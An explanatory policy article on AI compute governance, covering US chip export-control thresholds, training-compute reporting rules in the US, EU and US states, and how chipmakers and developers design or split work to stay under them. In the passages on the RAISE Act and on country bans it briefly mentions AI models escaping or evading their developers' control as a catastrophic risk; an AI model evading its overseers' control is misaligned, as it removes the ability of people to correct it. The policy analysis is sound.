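# Hybrid AI compute regimes: country-based chip access combined with universal limits on training runs

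## Two ways to limit AI computing power

Modern AI systems need very large amounts of computing power ("compute"), which they get from specialized chips that few companies can make. Governments can therefore influence AI development by restricting who receives the chips, or by setting rules for training runs above a certain size, regardless of who carries them out. A hybrid regime combines the two methods. The United States has tried both. It has restricted sales of the fastest chips to China since October 2022, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report their largest training runs.

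Governments and researchers defend limits on AI computing power on two main grounds. The first is strategic denial, which means keeping a rival state from obtaining a capability, or delaying it. The second is risk reduction, which means lowering the chance of catastrophic harm from an AI system, whoever builds it. A rule that serves one purpose may not serve the other, and checking whether it does requires defining some terms.

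### Chips, training runs and weights

For regulatory purposes, an AI chip is a high-end data center processor suited to the arithmetic that AI requires. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 appear most often in US rules. A data center is an industrial building that houses thousands of these chips, along with the networking that lets them work on one task and the power and cooling they need. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

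A model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, software feeds the model a piece of data (often text), measures the error in the model's prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next piece. A training run is this whole process for one model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on real numbers. The final weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

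Running a finished model is called inference. Producing a single answer takes far less computing power than training the model, but users request a great many. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Training and inference use the same chips, so withholding chips from a country limits its use of AI as well as its ability to build it, while a rule about training runs does not restrict inference.

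Data and algorithms matter too, but chips are easier to regulate, mostly because they are physical. Large clusters take up buildings the size of several football fields and need permits and power connections, so they are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed and memory. Sastry and colleagues point out that a small number of companies dominate the key steps in making them. None of this is true of an algorithm, which people can copy for free once someone publishes it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

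The same paper acknowledges that the case for chips has limits. Satellite images can reveal a data center but not what anyone is training inside it. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep changing how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Some narrow models with dangerous uses need little compute.

### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

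The United States sets its chip controls in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An export license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. When an exporter applies, officials consider the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, according to *Application Processing, Issuance and/or Denial*, an archived text of BIS's procedural rules.

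A license exception lets a company ship a controlled item without an individual license if it meets stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License exceptions* includes one for certain advanced computing items that requires the exporter to notify the agency beforehand.

When an export requires a license, the regulations set a review policy for how BIS decides whether to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023), the October 2023 chip rules applied a presumption of denial to applications for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and a presumption of approval to applications for most other destinations.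 The presumption of approval did not cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in those other destinations.

A "presumption of denial" is weaker than a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified in 2023 that the standard leaves room for approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes. The same study cites a report that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, although both are on its list of restricted firms. BIS can also change how it reviews exports of a chip without changing the technical thresholds. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

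### Rules about the recipient and rules about the run

The October 2022 controls are the standard example of a rule that depends on the recipient. They covered chips that performed more than 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. A company needed a license to send such a chip to China but, under this rule, did not need one to send the same chip to Germany.

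This is actor-based control. The Congressional Research Service uses that term only for BIS's list of named firms and treats country-based rules separately, but both sort buyers by identity. BIS has gradually come to define identity by ownership as well as location. Under the headquarters test, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever its chips are located.

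These rules usually refer to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. In 2023 its 23 members included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Haiti, Cyprus and the Central African Republic. The last three were not obvious contenders to train a leading AI model, but officials had drawn up the list for arms sales and then reused it for the chip rules.

Activity-based control depends on what someone does. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required US companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behavior. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds applied regardless of a company's size or how trusted it was. Sastry and colleagues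 wrote in early 2024 that no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, but that one appeared to have passed the biological threshold.

The two kinds of control also fail in different ways. An actor-based rule fails when a seller misjudges who is behind a purchase. For example, BIS found that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, as quoted in a client alert on later rules by the law firm Gibson Dunn. An activity-based rule fails when a developer hides or miscounts its computing operations, or when someone finds a way to build a dangerous model with fewer operations.

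### Which aim does each control serve?

In the founding documents, actor-based control mostly serves denial and activity-based control mostly serves risk reduction. The BIS official Thea Kendler explained the 2022 controls almost purely in terms of denial, saying that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (Kendler (2022), *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She was repeating a position that the national security adviser had set out the month before. The 2023 order, which required test results and reports from domestic companies, concerned dangers that could come from an American laboratory as easily as from any other.

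But a size limit can also be used for denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in total processing performance, the US measure of chip speed. This threshold is based on capacity, whereas the 2023 order counted operations in a training run, but it is still a limit on size. It applies only to those companies, so an American or French company could rent ten times as much from the same data center without triggering it. BIS says it wants to weaken the restricted companies'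 ability to train advanced models.

Even the 2023 order included part of this approach. It called for reports when foreign customers used US cloud services for training runs above the threshold, an idea researchers had proposed to close a gap in the 2022 chip controls.

A country ban can also serve safety. If a listed government or company would otherwise train and release an untested model that could help someone make a biological weapon, withholding chips makes that less likely. Sastry and colleagues accept that restricting specific actors' access to compute might be a key way to avert harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made a similar argument. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cites weapons of mass destruction among its reasons, and the 2026 remote-access rule adds cyberattacks.

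These passages support a country ban less than they seem to, because they describe only an adversary using AI on purpose. They don't cover a model that escapes its developers' control, or the same dangerous model built in California. A ban also has side effects that could raise the risk. Sastry and colleagues list worse geopolitical tension and a stronger incentive for the target to build its own chip industry, which would eventually put its training runs beyond the reach of any export rule. So a country ban reduces catastrophic risk only to the extent that the risk comes from the listed countries and the ban holds them back.

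The form of a rule is therefore weak evidence of its purpose. Its threshold, its exemptions, and the consequences for a developer who exceeds the threshold are stronger evidence.

### Hybrid regimes and the word "universal"

A hybrid regime combines country-based access to chips with a threshold on training runs that applies regardless of nationality. The United States had both elements from October 30, 2023, when the reporting order joined the chip controls, but they were in separate instruments. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put them into one regulation. It sorted countries into three tiers for chip access and required a license to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The threshold was the same for every country, but the chance of getting a license depended on the country's tier.

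"Universal" can mean two things, which are often confused. A limit is universal in wording if its text makes no exception for nationality, and universal in reach if it binds every developer who could exceed it. Executive Order 14110 came close to being universal in wording but was far from universal in reach. It covered US companies, so a laboratory in Beijing or Paris that trained its own model on its own machines did not have to report it.

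The Diffusion Rule reached further by using the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. BIS had already applied this rule to chips, and now extended it to unpublished models above the threshold that anyone, anywhere, trained on those chips. Since nearly all advanced chips depend on some American technology, the Diffusion Rule would have legally covered almost all such models. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn wrote that BIS's use of these rules had arguably exceeded its ability to enforce them abroad, and that it was unclear whether foreign developers would even learn that BIS claimed authority over their models, let alone comply. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so these doubts were never tested.

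The gap between a law's wording and its reach matters more for reducing risk than for denying computing power to a rival. A national law can achieve denial if the rival needs something the law controls, which for now includes advanced chips. But if any sufficiently large training run could start a catastrophe, runs outside the law's reach are as dangerous as those inside it, and possibly more so, since nobody is checking them.

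### Chronology

The Congressional Research Service gives a fuller list of the chip controls up to September 2025. The main events for hybrid regimes are these:

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS releases its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- **January 18, 2023:** BIS extends those controls to Macau.
- **October 17, 2023:** BIS tightens the chip thresholds and widens the use of the headquarters test.
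- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its 10^26 reporting threshold.
- **January 29, 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes that US cloud providers identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs.
- **October 2024:** BIS opens its validated end user program, which approves buyers in advance, to data centers worldwide.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
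- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces that it is rescinding the Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- **December 8, 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.
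- **January 15, 2026:** BIS moves H200-class exports to China to case-by-case review.
- **November 19, 2026:** BIS's remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

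## Measuring chips and measuring training runs

The two halves of a hybrid regime use different units. Export rules rate a chip by how fast it can calculate, while a training threshold such as 10^26 operations counts the total operations in a training run. Converting between them requires assumptions about how heavily and how long the chips are used. The conversion is useful because several US chip limits are meant to keep buyers away from very large training runs, and readers can't tell from the numbers in the rules how far short of such runs those limits keep buyers.

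### How export rules score a chip

The basic score is total processing performance (TPP). Most AI arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. To find a chip's TPP, an exporter goes through four steps:

1. Take the number of these multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions.
2. Double it, because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations.
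3. Multiply by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number.
4. Add up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, work this out for the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for gamers. It performs 330.3 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 5,284.8. (They label the 330.3 as multiply-and-add steps, but Nvidia's figure already counts both halves of each step, so it needs no further doubling.)

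The formula includes bit length because chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's scores differ across bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest.

The speed threshold in the October 2022 rule equals a TPP of 4,800, but the rule covered a chip only if it also met the connection threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits had offered "nearly comparable" ability to train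 AI models.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimeters. Without a density test, a manufacturer could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and the buyer could wire them together. To pass the density test, the manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same speed, which costs more. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but simplified the calculation anyway.

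The cut-offs from 2023 appear again in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the Diffusion Rule. A chip falls into a category if it matches either of that category's rows:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
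| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An exporter could send chips in the lighter category to China after notifying BIS, without an individual license. The 5.92 threshold is just below the A100's density of about 6.0.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around this table. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 threshold. A chip with that TPP could still fall into the lighter category if its density reached 3.2. But Nvidia used a large piece of silicon, about 814 square millimeters, which brought the H20's density down to 2.9, so the chip fell outside every row of the table.

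### Memory bandwidth

The H20 also exposed a gap in the table. The export rules took little account of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from memory. Memory bandwidth often limits inference more than TPP does, because a chip generating text has to read the model's weights from memory for each new word or word fragment and does fairly little arithmetic on them. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but reads memory faster, at roughly 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350, which made it a good chip for inference.

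BIS brought memory into the rules in stages. In December 2024 it put controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, officials reviewing notifications for lighter-category chips then had to check whether a chip had more than 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth or a TPP above 2,800. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China because of the chip's memory and connection speeds.

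The January 2026 license-review rule (Federal Register, 2026) made memory bandwidth a published cut-off. BIS will consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory.) The rule lists the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as chips that qualify. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set both limits just above those of a chip already on sale.

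The definition covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, which is meant to stop designers from moving memory to where it wouldn't be counted. A designer can leave out memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices, but only if that traffic already counts toward "interconnect bandwidth", which the exporter must also report.

### Who checks the score?

A buyer cannot tell a chip's TPP by looking at it, and in many cases the company that makes the chip can't either. Most AI chip designers hire a separate manufacturer, or foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that designers might misstate a chip's performance, that contracts might bar the foundry from examining the design file, and that the file might not be enough to determine the chip's performance. Another company might package several pieces of silicon into a faster product after they leave the foundry.

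In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled TPP, so its January 2025 rule relied more on transistor count and the generation of the manufacturing process, which manufacturers can verify. Advanced chips are now presumed to be controlled, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways companies can overcome that presumption.

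For H200-class exports to China, BIS requires an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity of every shipment. The laboratory may test a sample of the chips. This is a good check on whether a chip matches its description, but it ends when the chip leaves the country.

### Counting the operations in a training run

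There are two standard ways to estimate the size of a training run. One uses the hardware:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and a whole cluster stops when one part fails.

The other uses the model:

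**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations. If the developer trains on the data more than once, the tokens count each time. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of arithmetic, notably for comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text.

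Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model, from July 2024, to apply both formulas. It trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.8 million hours of H100 time and a utilization of 38% to 43%. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so at 40% utilization the first formula gives 4.4 × 10^25. The two results differ by about 16%. That is close enough to tell whether a run is near a threshold, but not to settle a dispute over a run that finished just below one.

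The methods also suit different people. A data center owner knows how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, but may not know what model the customer is training. The developer knows all three, usually before training starts, because developers set a budget of operations first.

The law also has to say which operations count. The Diffusion Rule counted later training such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model for particular tasks, but excluded the "collection and curation" of training data. Developers increasingly use one model to write training examples for another, and they could argue that this wording excluded the operations used to write those examples.

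### From TPP to 10^26

TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, so dividing it by the bit length gives the speed back. For training at 16 bits:

**operations = (TPP / 16) × 10^12 × utilization × seconds**

The November 2026 remote-access rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP. Dividing that by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second, of which 3 × 10^17 are useful at 40% utilization. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 333 million seconds, or 10.6 years.

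The Diffusion Rule supplies two more cases: the 26.9 million TPP that one buyer could receive in a year without an individual license, and the 790 million TPP that BIS allotted to most middle-tier countries for 2025 to 2027. The table assumes 40% utilization throughout:

| Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time to 10^26 at 16 bits | Time to 10^26 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | About 760 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
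| 26.9 million | About 1,700 | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 790 million | About 50,000 | 59 days | 29 days |

Perkins Coie's client alert *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also puts the largest limit, 790 million TPP, at roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

These times assume that one developer has all the chips from the first day, connects them well, and runs them on a single job without a break. They are inversely proportional to utilization. At 30% utilization, the job would take 14 years under the smallest limit and 78 days under the largest. At 50%, those times would fall to 8.5 years and 47 days.

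Lower precision matters more, at least on paper. A chip with a given TPP performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so switching to 8 bits halves the time a training run takes. The total number of operations stays the same, since the second formula has no term for precision, and the usual training thresholds count every operation equally regardless of precision.

In practice the gain is smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, largely at 8 bits. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours of H800 time for the main training run, which implies that it used only about 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak. That equals 35% of their 16-bit peak, so the 16-bit column, at 40% utilization, already assumes slightly faster training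 than DeepSeek achieved. The 8-bit column is better read as a lower bound on the time. Dividing TPP by 16 errs in the other direction for some newer chips. It overstates how fast they train at 16 bits, because they are disproportionately fast at very low precision and exporters must report the highest score.

The simple conversion also ignores the fact that the 26.9 million TPP was an annual allowance. A buyer who took the full amount every January and kept all the chips running would have reached 10^26 in about 2.6 years, not 4.7. It also ignores the fact that the 790 million TPP was for a whole country, so the 59 days apply only if a government or company could put all the country's new chips on one job.

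How strict the 12 million limit is depends on what a company wants to train. The limit looks very strict compared with 10^26, and it would keep a restricted company far from the largest training runs. But at 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second, the company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which was among the best published models at the end of 2024, in about four months.

### Chips built to fit

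Chip companies can design products to fall just below a fixed cut-off. Gaming cards that score below 4,800 are exempt from the density test. The RTX 4090 scored above that, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for China with about 11% fewer cores, which lowered the score to roughly 4,700. Gupta and colleagues note that China's market for gaming hardware was worth about $33 billion in 2023, and they expect manufacturers to keep producing chips just below any threshold BIS sets.

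Their main evidence concerns the H20. In November 2024 Tencent, a Chinese technology company, released a language model called Hunyuan-Large along with its training code. Gupta and colleagues searched the code for settings that only certain chips support. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in the A100's generation. It also turned on a feature for moving data directly between chips, which Nvidia reserves for its data center products. These settings left a short list that included the A100, the H100 and the H20, and nothing in the code could narrow it. The paper identifies the chip as the H20 because Tencent stated in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s.

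So the central finding depends on Tencent having truthfully named the chip it used. A company using smuggled chips would have a reason to claim it had used a legal one. But Tencent had openly said it used A100s for an image model earlier that year, which makes a false claim less likely.

Tencent got around the H20's weaknesses mostly with ordinary engineering. It built Hunyuan-Large as a mixture of experts, trained it partly at 16 bits instead of 32, and used a Microsoft software library that divides a model's data among many chips. The H20's memory also helped, at 96 gigabytes compared with 80 in the common version of the H100. By TPP, the H20 has about 15% of the H100's performance, so a developer needs between six and seven times as many H20s as H100s. Gupta and colleagues' estimate of three-quarters therefore looks much too high for training.

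Training Hunyuan-Large took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, based on the 52 billion parameters it uses per token and the roughly 7 trillion training tokens Tencent reported. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H20s could do that in about 43 days. Tencent reported that the model matched or beat Llama 3.1 on several benchmarks, though the largest Llama 3.1 took about 17 times as many operations. This is evidence that a limit on individual chips did not stop a Chinese company from training a good model. But the run used only about 2% of 10^26 operations, and Gupta and colleagues compared the model with other open models, not with the best closed ones. They call hardware-based export controls futile in their subtitle, though one run of this size can't show that, because the controls could still have made training slower and more expensive, or kept Chinese companies out of the largest runs.

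DeepSeek V3 followed a month later and strengthened the case. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and that BIS had restricted in 2023. The two models show different weaknesses in the controls. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for training, so the 2022 rule had set its limit in the wrong place. The H20 was much slower, but Tencent made up for that with more chips and with software.

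The US government closed the H20 gap in April 2025 but reopened it that August. It now also considers, case by case, license applications for the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The H20 is therefore no longer the fastest Nvidia chip that a Chinese company might be able to buy legally, and the 2024 evidence is out of date.

The January 2026 rule also makes redesigning chips less rewarding. To get case-by-case review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch. Under the Federal Register text, a product's exports to China, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to US customers. A chip designed only for China would have no US sales, so its export limit would be zero.

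### What the measures miss

A chip limit restricts capacity, regardless of how that capacity is used. A company could use 760 H100s to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and the TPP would be the same. For years, the rules also did not cover remote use of chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import.

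Limits on individual chips also don't restrict how many a buyer can acquire. While exporters could sell H20s freely, 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would have reached 10^26 operations in about 195 days. Training on smaller chips is less efficient, because dividing a model among more chips means more time spent passing data between them. Connections between chips therefore matter, even though BIS dropped them from the basic test in 2023. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on chip-to-chip networking to cap the size of training runs directly. Such limits need to be in the hardware. Nvidia used software to disable direct data transfer between its RTX 4090 gaming cards, and in 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that turned it back on.

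A training threshold has the opposite problem, because it counts the compute used to train one model but not the compute the developer used to work out how to train it. DeepSeek said that its figures for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. A company might use more compute on failed and exploratory runs than on the final one, with every run below the threshold. The omission of inference also matters more now that developers have built models that improve their answers by working on them for longer, since those extra operations happen after training. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared, but whether training compute also tracks danger is disputed.

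Splitting a run across several sites makes both kinds of limit harder to apply. The total number of operations stays the same, but each data center owner sees only a part, and only the developer can add the parts together. The November 2026 rule therefore combines the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and balance work over a network as a unified whole. A restricted company that rented just under 12 million TPP at each of ten separate data centers, and could train across all of them efficiently, would reach 10^26 operations in a little over a year instead of 10.6 years. Connecting the sites well enough to do so might make them "linked" and put their combined capacity over the limit, but the owners might not know that their customer had connected them. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for industry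 to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

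## Training-compute thresholds that apply to every developer

Several governments have set training-compute thresholds that apply to developers whatever their home country. Developers above a threshold must disclose their safety practices, and some must also test their models and protect the weights. No rule now in force caps the size of a training run.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Who must act | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
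|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Companies developing such models; owners of very large clusters | $10,000 and a year in prison | Ended January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10^25 | Companies that put such models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
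| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026) | 10^26 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill, 2026) | 10^26 | Developers, with more duties at higher revenue and AI spending | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not enacted |

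### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 required a developer to report a large training run, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over its safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote testing guidance, the developer had to report any tests it had conducted on certain dangers, such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

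Models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, are far smaller than the models behind chatbots, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that both thresholds were interim, to last until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

A separate test covered hardware. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, had to report its location and capacity. At 16 bits, that peak takes about 101,000 H100s and equals a total processing performance of 1.6 billion in export-control terms, over 130 times the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so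 the test covered sites where someone could pass the threshold that quickly, even if nobody had trained anything there yet. The order did not say at what precision to measure the peak, and at 8 bits about 50,000 H100s would have been enough.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that sets a penalty of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both for willfully refusing to supply information. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

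### The EU AI Act

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower and gave it a different legal role. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The provider therefore has to make the case for an exception above the threshold, the Commission has to make it below, and the Commission can grant or impose these exceptions without changing the law.

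Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

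The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

The American and European thresholds date from the same few months, so technical progress does not explain the gap between them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25, which covered the best products already on sale. The American order had set its general threshold above the compute used to train any publicly known model, so it applied only to the next generation. Each threshold suits its purpose, since the order was meant to give the government early warning and the AI Act regulates products.

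### California, New York and Illinois

The states kept the American threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Every developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize developers that violate theirs.

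New York's amended law is very similar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

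The New York law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts but not safety, so the requirement does not work as a safety license.

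New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the March 2026 amendment removed that ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

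The revenue test weakens the claim that these laws apply to every developer. At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A new company can raise that much from investors before it has any revenue. In New York, its transparency report would have to include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. The company would still have to report safety incidents, but the law's main penalty clause names only large developers.

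Illinois passed a third such law in July 2026. It is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Federal law and preemption

Congress has not enacted a training-compute threshold or preempted (overridden) the state laws. President Trump has tried to weaken them through a December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), in which he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, and told his advisers to draft a preemption bill. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois both went ahead with their laws afterward.

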